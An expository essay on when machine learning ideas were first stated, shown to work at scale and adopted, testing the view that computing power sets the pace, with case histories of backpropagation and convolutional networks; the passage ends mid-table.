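# When Machine Learning Ideas Were Stated, Shown to Work at Scale, and Adopted

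## Three dates in the history of an idea, and the view that computing power sets the pace

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many of its best-known methods are older than they look. Researchers may describe a method years or decades before anyone gets it to beat the alternatives on a hard problem, and more years may pass before most leading systems use it. A method's "invention" therefore has at least three reasonable dates, and the choice among them matters for a dispute about why AI advances when it does.

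One side of that dispute, the compute-driven view, holds that the timing of progress depends mainly on how much computing power is available, with ideas arriving when the hardware allows. Its defenders often point to multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea independently. They argue that if an idea turns up in several places at about the same time, it can't have depended on any one person's brilliance, so something in the surrounding conditions must have brought it about. This argument is ambiguous, because "at about the same time" may refer to when the idea was written down, when a machine using it first worked, or when a product using it came into general use.

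### Networks, training and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives the answer, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word of a text. The weights w and the offsets b are the network's parameters, and large networks have many billions of them.

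Training is the search for good parameter values. The parameters usually start out random. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It then repeats these steps with each new batch.

Compute is the arithmetic needed to train and run a network, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. If a network uses every parameter once per item of data, running it on that item takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × items of data. A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion words of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Making both numbers ten times larger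 multiplies the compute by a hundred, so it's easy to see why people suspect that hardware limits how soon ideas can be put to use.

### The three dates, and how to find them

The *first statement* of an idea is the earliest dated public document that describes it well enough for a competent engineer of the period to implement it. A page of equations for changing each weight would qualify, but a remark that machines ought to learn from their mistakes would not. Cases in between require judgment about how much detail is enough, and whether an older document describes the same idea or only a related one. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas faced this problem in their 1922 list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their most serious difficulty, they thought, was that one claimant's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's.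 They listed both Kant and Laplace for the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in much more scientific detail.

*Demonstration at scale* is the first result in which the idea beats the best alternatives on a large, demanding task. People can disagree about whether the task was large by the standards of its day and whether the competing methods were strong, since new methods often look impressive next to a weak rival. The result is even harder to judge when the winning system contains several new ideas, because someone has to decide which of them deserves the credit.

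A working version can fall well short of this, and even a working version is harder to build than it sounds. The steamboat was one of Ogburn and Thomas's examples. In a passage quoted in Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they listed five men with claims to it: Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symmington. Anyone who has seen a boat and a steam engine can think of combining them, but according to *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022), a functioning steamboat needed a hull, engine, transmission and propulsion that all suited one another.

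*Spread* is the period in which most leading systems of the relevant kind come to use the idea. One can date it by listing the leading systems for each year and seeing when those that use the idea go from a few to a majority. The answer depends on which systems count as leading and how narrowly the kind is defined, since a method may be standard in image recognition and absent from language processing. It also depends on developers publishing their designs, which they often don't.

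Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, sorts Ogburn's work on invention into origins, diffusion and effects, and reports an estimate that Ogburn made in 1933 with his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan. They put the median time from the origin of an invention to its being ready for commerce at 33 years, within a range of two years to several hundred. In 1935 Gilfillan gave averages for more stages, with 176 years from the first thought of an invention to the first working machine or patent, then 24 years to practical use, 14 to commercial success and another 12 to important use. He still counted a working machine and a patent as the same milestone, although a patent can describe a machine that nobody has yet got to work.

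To judge whether hardware caused a delay, one also needs the *feasible date*, the earliest date at which existing hardware, data and knowledge would have allowed a working version. This date can only be estimated. Without it, one cannot tell whether a demonstration came late because the machines were too slow or because nobody tried once they were fast enough.

### Three versions of the compute-driven view

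The claim that compute sets the pace could mean that compute determines when people conceive ideas. This is somewhat plausible, because researchers get ideas from experiments and cheap computing lets them run more experiments. But it is hard to reconcile with methods that were first stated decades before any machine could run them at a useful size.

A weaker version of this view applies only to demonstration. It holds that people can come up with ideas at any time, but can't show that they work at scale until hardware is powerful enough. If that's right, demonstrations at scale should follow soon after the hardware makes them feasible. A method that could have beaten its rivals on the machines of 1995, but didn't until 2012, would count against this version.

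Computing power might instead determine when a method is adopted. Some methods help large networks a great deal but small ones only a little, so developers have a reason to switch only once their networks have grown. This version of the view would be weakened if developers with ample computing power kept ignoring a proven method because its software was awkward or they were used to something else.

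An idea can fit one of these versions and contradict the other two. The versions also have different practical consequences. If computing power determines only when ideas are shown to work at scale, published papers may already contain methods that will outperform others on the hardware of ten years from now, but if it also determines when ideas are conceived, there is no such backlog.

Supporters of the compute-driven view usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion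 Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computation defeated systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

These examples are about when ideas were shown to work. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could choose chess moves by searching ahead. The falling cost of computing after that can't explain why anyone thought of the idea, but it may well explain why a machine didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Sutton doesn't claim more than this. In his speech example, success came when massive computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use", so ideas were still needed.

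*The Bitter Lesson* also gives some support to the adoption version, since statistical methods took over language processing gradually, over decades. But Sutton explains researchers' slowness mostly by their psychology. They were attached to systems that worked the way they believed their own minds worked, and they planned as if the available computation would stay constant. So the essay that people most often cite for compute also describes a different cause of delay. It is good evidence about which kind of method wins in the long run, but much weaker evidence about the year in which that happens.

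### The argument from multiple discovery

The argument from coincidences is older than computers. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced the influence of this theory of multiple discovery in sociology to the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber in 1917 and to Ogburn and Thomas in 1922. He also pointed out that people had been arriving at the theory independently for centuries, and his partial list of them includes Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

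Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Independent researchers often make the same discovery, sometimes within months of one another.
2. If discovery depended mainly on rare personal gifts, this would be uncommon.
3. So the discoverers share a cause, presumably the knowledge and tools that were available to all of them.
4. Once that stock is sufficient, somebody will make the discovery before long, and it matters little who.
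5. In AI, the last ingredient to arrive is compute. So compute sets the date.

Ogburn and Thomas supplied the first three steps. According to Godin, they held that inherited mental ability is stable while culture varies widely, so changes in what people invent must come from culture. Ogburn's favourite example was calculus. He held that Leibniz would have developed it without Newton, and that another mathematician would have done so without either of them.

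Merton studied the fourth step. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the right knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He had already gone further in 1961, in a passage that appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, where he argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that singletons, the discoveries that only one person makes, need special explanation. This is plausible because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them tend to drop the work, so the second discovery is never recorded. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard describing how he abandoned a set of questions after seeing that several other authors were pursuing the same line of work. But the theory is hard to test, because any singleton can be reclassified as a discovery that others would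 have made if they had had the chance.

Nothing in the sociologists' work supports the fifth step. Merton's conditions include knowledge and the attention of many investigators, and compute would be one tool among others. To conclude that compute sets the date because the prerequisites do, one has to show that the other prerequisites were already in place.

Another problem is that "discovery" can refer to any stage from the first idea to adoption. Kelly, who believes in technological inevitability, reports a rule of thumb from the inventor Danny Hillis. For a given invention, thousands of people think of the possibility, perhaps a thousand see how it might be done, a hundred work out the details, ten get a device working reliably and one persuades the world to adopt it. The figures are only illustrative, but if the pattern is roughly right, coincidence is common at the idea stage and rare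 by adoption, so its frequency at one stage is not good evidence about the other.

The wartime race to release nuclear energy is a real example of this. Kelly draws on the physicist Spencer Weart, who found that six teams working in isolation in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the formula for the critical mass of a chain reaction. Four teams treated it as mere theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two made a bomb. The number of discoverers is therefore six if the formula counts as the discovery, but one if the bomb does.

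### What the Mechanize examples date

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, is the best-known recent version of the argument. Their company aims to automate all jobs. They argue that technologies form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design, so humanity will develop roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and attempts to steer this process can only delay it. Their evidence is that societies isolated from each other, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, arrived at similar technologies, and that inventions tend to appear in several places soon after they become possible.

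Their most striking coincidence is the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. Both filings were only documents, and Bell's apparatus first carried intelligible speech on 10 March, more than three weeks later. The coincidence largely disappears if we compare working telephones instead, because, as Kelly notes, at least three people besides Gray had built working models years earlier.

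The jet engine example dates a different event, the first run on a test bench. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. These tests went beyond a first statement of the idea, but the engines were still far from beating the best piston engines at anything. The patent applications were much further apart than the tests. Whittle applied in January 1930, several years before von Ohain.

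The next example is GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough compute to train a model of that level became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This is a demonstration at scale after a short wait of about two years. But it isn't a multiple discovery, since it involves only one model from one company. The 2020 figure is also a feasible date for the hardware alone, assuming the ideas, data and know-how were already in place.

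The telephone and GPT-4 are each fair examples, but they illustrate different things. Two people wrote down the idea for the telephone on the same day, which tells us nothing about compute or any equivalent of it. GPT-4 was a big result that arrived soon after the hardware, but its timing isn't evidence of when people have ideas. Treating the two as one pattern, in which inventions appear as soon as conditions permit, is misleading because it leads readers to believe that compute determines when people have ideas, which neither example supports.

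### The objections, and what survives them

The fullest reply is *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company that wants AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Drago grants that simultaneous invention is unsurprising, because many clever people look at the same new technology and see the same next step, but he disputes that this means technology follows a fixed path.

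Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago finds this unconvincing because handcarts and wheelbarrows need none. The two sides hardly disagree about the dates, since the idea did appear twice and did not spread in one of the two places.

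Drago also cites the Greek astronomical computer of the second century BC, which was unmatched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can answer that people did eventually reach that level again. Drago objects that if any delay is allowed, no evidence could ever count against the theory, and that the eventual spread of a technology is a different matter from its invention. I think this is his best point, but it can be addressed by stating the event and the period before counting. For example, the prediction "Several teams will publish this within two years" could turn out to be false.

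His last example is AI itself. Google chose to publish the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer, but "decades" is a guess. He cites the steep fall since 2020 in experts' forecasts of how long it will take, which shows that progress surprised them but not what caused it. Still, the example does expose a weakness in the GPT-4 argument. NVIDIA's revenue depends on what customers decide to buy, so if compute was plentiful by 2020, that was partly because people had already bet on ideas that needed it.

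Two respondents on the discussion forum LessWrong gave different answers. One accepted that technologies have prerequisites, but argued that small events and a few individuals change which technologies people pursue. The main example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. A nuclear war would certainly have changed the dates of later inventions, but the example is little help in explaining when inventions appear without such a catastrophe. Movable type is a better example. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but casting type for thousands of characters was difficult, and the method spread widely in Europe, where alphabets are short.

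The other respondent agreed with Mechanize about the tree and held that people control only how they apply technologies and who benefits. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries because submarines lacked propulsion and life support. A determinist would expect missing prerequisites to cause such a delay, but these were prerequisites for useful submarines, and Drebbel built the first one without them.

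Even if the critics are right on every count, the argument still shows that a first statement seldom depends on one person, provided that the knowledge is in place and enough people are looking. Losing a discoverer then delays the idea, possibly by a long time. Kelly cites the biographer Walter Isaacson's estimate that without Einstein the world would have waited at least ten more years for relativity. Ten years is a small delay in the history of physics, but it is five times the gap between hardware and model in the GPT-4 example.

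Coincidences between first statements can't establish how soon a demonstration follows or whether anyone adopts the result. They also can't separate the effect of computing power from that of the other prerequisites. That requires cases in which the idea was already written down, people were already interested, and only computing power was missing.

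## Backpropagation: stated several times between 1970 and 1986

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributes to the network's error, so that a training program can move every weight in the right direction. Almost all current networks learn with it. A Finnish student wrote the method down in 1970, and three researchers made it famous in 1986. The compute-driven view doesn't seem to explain this delay well, even though computing became about a thousand times cheaper in between. The 1986 experiments needed so little arithmetic that a computer from the 1960s could have run them, and the people who turned the method down mostly had reasons other than a lack of computing power.

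### A two-layer example

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units (units that lie between input and output) and one output y. The hidden units replace negative values with zero. With w and v for the weights, and leaving out the offsets, the forward pass is:

h₁ = max(0, w₁x), h₂ = max(0, w₂x), y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Suppose x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1.5, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1. Then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and y = −1. If the right answer is 1, the error E = ½(y − 1)² is 2. The backward pass finds the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which E changes as that weight increases:

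1. E changes with y at the rate y − 1 = −2.
2. In the output, v₁ multiplies h₁, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. The gradient for v₂ is −2 × 3 = −6.
3. E changes with h₁ at the rate −2 × v₁ = −4, and with h₂ at the rate −2 × v₂ = 2.
4. Both hidden units are in their positive range, where their slope is 1, so these rates pass through unchanged. Multiplying them by x gives −8 for w₁ and 4 for w₂.

Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the error from 2 to about 1.92, as expected from the gradient of −8. Training by small steps against the gradient is called gradient descent.

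All of this is the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the two rates when one quantity affects another through an intermediate. The clever part is ordering the work so that the program calculates the −2 once and uses it for everything below. Each weight takes one multiplication in the forward pass and about two in the backward pass, one for its own gradient and one to carry the error down a layer. This is where the factor of six in the formula for training compute comes from. The result holds well beyond neural networks. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, puts the limit at three times the number of multiplications in the original calculation, however many inputs there are.

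Without backpropagation, one could measure each weight's effect on the error by changing that weight slightly and running the network again, but a million weights would require a million extra runs per update. Applying the chain rule separately to each route through the network is no better, since ten layers of ten units have only 900 weights but ten billion routes from the first layer to the last. Backpropagation avoids this by combining the routes at each unit as it works backward from the error. For this reason Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, rejects the common remark that backpropagation is just the chain rule, which Leibniz had in 1676.

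Backpropagation requires the program to store the intermediate values from the forward pass, and the units must have a usable slope. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere else, so the backward pass multiplies the error by zero and the weights don't change. Most neural network researchers of the 1960s used such units.

### From flight paths to neural networks

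Control engineers had much of the method by about 1960. They wanted to choose a series of actions, such as the steering of an aircraft, that would give the best final result. An early action affects the result only through all the later stages, so they worked backwards from the end to find how much each action mattered. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, they were building on a technique that control theorists already knew widely in the 1950s. Henry Kelley published such a method for optimal flight paths in 1960. Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus followed soon after, and Dreyfus derived it from the chain rule alone in 1962. None of this work concerned neural networks, although a network's layers behave mathematically like the stages of a flight.

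Seppo Linnainmaa arrived at the method while studying rounding errors, the small inaccuracies that computers introduce at each step of a long calculation, for his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. To find how much each error affects the final answer, he worked backwards through the calculation, and he included a FORTRAN program in the thesis. His version handles any sequence of differentiable steps, so it covers neural networks, but he did not mention them. He doesn't seem to have taken the method from control theory. Griewank reports that he had studied some optimisation and found it uninteresting, and that the idea came to him one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wrote the thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English in 1976, and never promoted them as an efficient way to compute gradients. Liu found that hardly anyone cited the thesis before the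 2010s.

Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks at Harvard in about 1971. He said he got it by translating Freud into mathematics: if A causes B and B carries an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A. He had studied a little control theory, but the control theorist on his committee, Yu-Chi Ho, was sceptical and told him to prove some theorems first. By Werbos's account, the committee later agreed that the method would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by applying it to a model of nationalism and political assimilation. He also added it to a statistics package at MIT, where anyone on the system could use it.

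Sources disagree about how much Werbos wrote on neural networks in his 1974 thesis. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) credits him with proposing the method for multilayer networks that year. In his online post *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber calls the relevant passage "preliminary" and dates the explicit proposal to a 1982 paper. Werbos had announced the method in a 1978 article, but the appendix explaining it was left out because of page limits.

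David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out backpropagation again in 1982. He knew that Frank Rosenblatt, who built early learning machines called perceptrons, had tried sending error signals back through a network in 1962 using rules of thumb. Rumelhart wanted a principled version, so he extended a standard rule for training a single layer to several layers. He recognised only afterwards that the result was ordinary gradient descent. He later said he had "no idea" that Werbos had worked on backpropagation.

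Two more versions appeared in 1985. David Parker called his "learning-logic", and Yann LeCun published what Rumelhart's team described as a roughly similar scheme. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) acknowledged in their short paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently. This acknowledgement covers their independence from the San Diego team, but not from Werbos, whose paper had been out for three years. Parker's date is also uncertain, because the neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg gives it as 1982 in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. Grossberg lists Werbos among the inventors too, though Werbos remembered Grossberg telling him in the 1970s that his work was either wrong or already done.

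### What counts as the same idea

The date of the first statement of backpropagation depends on which idea one means, and the name is a poor guide. Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating" for a different method, and Linnainmaa described backpropagation without using the phrase or discussing neural networks.

| Idea | First statement | Other defensible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Getting all the derivatives of a general calculation in one backward pass | Linnainmaa, 1970 | 1960, if Kelley's stage-by-stage version is general enough |
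| Using that method to train neural networks | Werbos, 1982 | 1974, if the discussion in his thesis is detailed enough |
| Finding that it produces useful internal representations | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 1967–68, if a network trained by a related method counts |

Whether backpropagation dates from 1960 or 1970 depends on how general the method has to be. Schmidhuber calls Kelley's work a precursor because the methods of the 1960s passed derivatives only from each stage to the one before. They did not handle connections that skip stages, or save computation when most connections are missing. That's a real difference, but a simple layered network has no connections that skip layers, so Kelley's method would have worked for the example above. Schmidhuber used to be less definite. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he dated backpropagation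 to 1970 "± a Decade or so", and in his 2014 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, he called the systems of the 1960s already efficient, at least in the sense of reusing intermediate results.

The method may predate 1970. Griewank writes that Ostrovskii, working on models of chemical processes, discovered and used it about five years before Linnainmaa. Ostrovskii's paper appeared in 1971, so Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis is the earlier public document if a Finnish master's thesis counts as public.

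The thesis contained all the mathematics needed to train a neural network. An engineer could have applied it by treating the network's error as the final result and its weights as the inputs. But few people who wanted to train networks would have looked in a thesis on rounding errors, and nothing in it suggests that training networks this way would be worthwhile. The later dates are therefore more useful for the history of neural networks, though 1970 is a strong candidate for the history of mathematics.

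### Schmidhuber's complaint and Hinton's reply

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. He says the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents a method must say so on learning of the earlier work. In his account, Linnainmaa published backpropagation, Werbos applied it to networks, and Rumelhart's team then ran experiments on a known method without citing either of them. He says some of those who republished it in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work even in later surveys. He sees this as part of a wider pattern in which English-speaking researchers wrote a history that omits the Soviet and Japanese work of the 1960s and 1970s. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since many of his corrections benefit his own laboratory.

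Schmidhuber set out that rule on his blog in 2015, shortly after Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, had published an article on deep learning in *Nature* with two colleagues. The dispute resumed in 2020, when Schmidhuber objected to the reasons given for awarding Hinton the Honda Prize. In a reply quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton conceded most of the point about invention: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the team did not know the history when it first published. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this was what made it popular. The dispute resurfaced when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s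 Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) cites Schmidhuber among the critics.

The 1986 publications partly support both men. In a longer book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams said their main theoretical contribution was an efficient way of computing the derivatives. The method was already known. Their main empirical contribution was to show that the "apparently fatal" problem of local minima hardly mattered in a wide variety of tasks. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that any small change makes worse, although a much better setting exists elsewhere. Only experiments could show how often networks get stuck in one. The team trained networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, a small logic problem that requires hidden units, and the networks got stuck twice. A network for adding binary numbers got stuck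 about half the time, but adding a hidden unit fixed this.

Their best demonstration used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. The team trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right, though four is a very small test. More impressively, one hidden unit had learned to distinguish English people from Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The input didn't contain these features, since each person just had a separate input unit. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that this was what interested psychologists.

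Schmidhuber's best counterexample is the work of Shun-ichi Amari, who proposed in 1967 to train multilayer networks by gradient descent. With a student, Amari trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, and it learned internal representations of patterns that a single layer can't separate. So the 1986 paper was not the first to show a network learning its own features. But Schmidhuber says backpropagation is generally more efficient than Amari's approach, so Amari's result doesn't show how well backpropagation itself would work. Hinton's narrower claim still stands, and it is substantial because doubts about whether the method would work had put off nearly everyone who heard of it, including Hinton.

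### Could the computers of 1970 have run the experiments?

The family-tree network had 576 weights and 54 offsets, and the team ran through the 100 training facts 1,500 times. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training example, training took about 570 million operations (6 × 630 × 100 × 1,500), compared with about 94,000 for the exclusive-or network.

For heavy computing in 1970, Linnainmaa had access to an IBM 7094 in Copenhagen, a model from 1962. At a conservative 50,000 floating-point operations a second, it would have taken about three hours to run the family-tree experiment and about two seconds to run exclusive-or. The weights, their gradients and their latest changes come to fewer than 2,000 numbers, which would have fit in its memory. The fastest computers of 1970 would have finished in minutes. These experiments were therefore feasible by 1970, and the hardware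 for them existed even earlier.

Marvin Minsky, who had doubted in a 1969 book with Seymour Papert that learning could extend to multilayer networks, disagreed. In a 1991 interview quoted by Liu, he said that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" because backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions. That count is about right, since the family-tree network processed 150,000 examples, but each example took fewer than 4,000 operations.

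The expense is a better argument. Research takes many runs, most of them failures, and a hundred three-hour runs would have been a lot for a graduate student to request. Werbos took computer courses partly to get machine time. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and on the website Serious Science he puts the gain at 10,000 times between the 1960s and the 1980s. At the lower prices, Hinton could write a program over a weekend and see what happened. Larger networks would also have been slow on the old machines. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski trained in the mid-1980s, had 18,629 weights, and putting it through 150,000 examples would have taken the 7094 nearly four days.

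Still, people who rejected backpropagation rarely cited the cost of computing. By Werbos's account, when he showed Minsky his method in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produces only 1s and 0s, and that no one would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Bernard Widrow, who had spent years trying to train two-layer networks, said he would have loved to have backpropagation, but nobody then knew about using smooth units. When Rumelhart told Hinton about the method in 1982, Hinton explained why it wouldn't work, then tried it for an obscure purpose and lost interest. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks with random units and a more elegant theory, and returned to backpropagation only after failing for more than a year to make them work well. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, and all of them refused because real neurons don't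 send each other real numbers. Hinton and his group resisted the method in the 1980s, when computing was much cheaper than in 1970. Backpropagation was also about ten times faster than the Boltzmann method, as Sejnowski found in 1983.

Cheap computing probably helped indirectly. Liu suggests that earlier researchers distrusted gradient descent because of local minima, and that cheap computing would have let them discover how little these matter. This is plausible, because only experiments could remove that doubt. But it implies only that compute was one influence on what researchers were willing to try, not that they had to wait for faster machines.

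### Three teams in two years

LeCun, Parker and Rumelhart's team all published backpropagation in 1985 and 1986, which makes it a real multiple discovery. Werbos had a working version by 1974 and published it for networks in 1982, so the idea had been possible for years. The change by the mid-1980s was that more people wanted it. Interest in neural networks was recovering, and Minsky and Papert's question about multilayer machines was still open. After a conference in 1979, Rumelhart had decided to spend five years on the subject, and he and his colleagues read all the literature they could find. People who read the same books and worry about the same unsolved problem are likely to solve it at about the same time. Cheaper computers may also have contributed to the revival, but the timing of these publications isn't enough to tell how much.

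The people who discovered the method between 1970 and 1986 included a student of rounding errors, a chemical process modeller and a social scientist with an interest in Freud. Griewank adds Bert Speelpenning, who reached it in 1980 while automating the writing of computer code. They were working on different problems and mostly didn't know of one another, which is good evidence that the mathematics did not need a unique genius. But sixteen years is a long span for discoveries to be called simultaneous, and a longer period will always include more people. Computing also became about a thousand times cheaper over those years, so the discoverers can't all have been responding to the same level of computing power.

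None of the statements of backpropagation between 1970 and 1986 showed it working at scale. The 1986 experiments used tiny tasks and did not compare backpropagation with the best alternative on a demanding problem. It later did well at recognising handwritten digits, but a rival method, the support vector machine, then did better, and Hinton recalls that the machine learning community "really lost interest". Schmidhuber reckons that researchers took four decades after Linnainmaa's thesis to accept plain backpropagation as a way to train deep networks, shortly before neural networks took over image recognition after 2012.

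## Convolutional networks: from small digit readers to ImageNet

Convolutional networks, which took over image recognition after 2012, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, described one in 1980, and a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. The result that convinced the field came 23 years later, from a network that took millions of times as much arithmetic to train. The compute-driven view therefore fits this history much better than it fits the history of backpropagation. But by 2012 researchers also had a huge collection of labelled photographs to train on, and video games had created a market for a chip that happened to suit neural networks.

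### One small filter, used everywhere

Take a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, and a filter with two weights, −1 and 1. Put the filter over the first two pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight above it and add the results: (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0. Then slide the filter along one pixel at a time and do the same. The five results are:

0, 5, 0, 0, −5

The 5 marks where the row turns from dark to bright, and the −5 marks where it turns dark again. If the bright patch moves one pixel to the right, so does the 5. This sliding calculation is called convolution, and its results form a feature map.

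Each result is the output of one unit. If all five units had their own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 30 weights. Connecting each unit to only two neighbouring pixels reduces this to 10, and making all the units use the same two weights, which is called weight sharing, reduces it to 2. During training, backpropagation gives a correction for each weight at each position, and the program adds up the corrections for each weight. An example with an edge on the left of the picture therefore also improves the detection of edges on the right.

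Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of arithmetic, since the two weights in the example still require ten multiplications. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter is therefore far too low for these networks, and the estimate has to be based on connections instead. One of the 1989 digit readers had 2,578 parameters but 98,442 connections.

Real networks use many two-dimensional filters in each layer, and later layers combine simple features such as edges into more complicated shapes. Pooling layers are often placed between the convolutional layers to summarise neighbouring outputs, so that small shifts in the image matter less.

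### From five digits to a thousand kinds of object

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network modelled on a theory of the visual cortex. The cells in each layer formed planes, and all the cells in a plane had the same input weights at different positions. The network learned without labels. When a pattern appeared, the program strengthened the inputs of the cells that responded most and copied the change to the rest of their planes. After seeing the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, the network had a separate output cell for each digit, and it still recognised them when Fukushima moved or slightly distorted them. It could learn all ten digits only with careful tuning. Fukushima thought it needed more planes, but his computer didn't have enough memory to try this.

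He had published preliminary reports in 1979, so the first statement of the architecture dates from 1979 or 1980. Training such a network by backpropagation came later. The Bell Labs team credited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with describing weight sharing in 1986. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, the team (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) applied it to images of real handwritten digits from US mail and got an error rate of 5.0%.

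A second paper by the same team, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), reported a 3.4% error rate for a network with a quarter as many parameters as an earlier version. The test included 700 printed digits, which the network read perfectly, so its error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. To reach 1% error on handwriting, it had to reject 9% of the digits as too uncertain. The team believed this matched the best methods of the day. One could therefore date the demonstration at scale to 1989, but the team called digit reading "a relatively simple machine vision task".

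Photographs of ordinary objects are much harder to classify than handwritten digits. ImageNet contains over 15 million web images, labelled by people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and allowed a program five guesses per image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a winning error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of 18.2%, would also have won.

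Their network, now known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and used rectified units, which train faster than the older kind. It also used dropout, a new method that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that units can't depend too much on one another. The team also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Without these two measures, it overfitted badly, fitting the training images much better than new ones.

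| Network | Size | Training data | Hardware and training time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 1980 | About 11,300 cells | 5 digits, 20 times each | Unnamed computer, time not stated | Not stated |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989, first paper | 9,760 parameters | 7,291 digits, 23 passes | SUN-4/260 workstation, 3 days | 5.0% |
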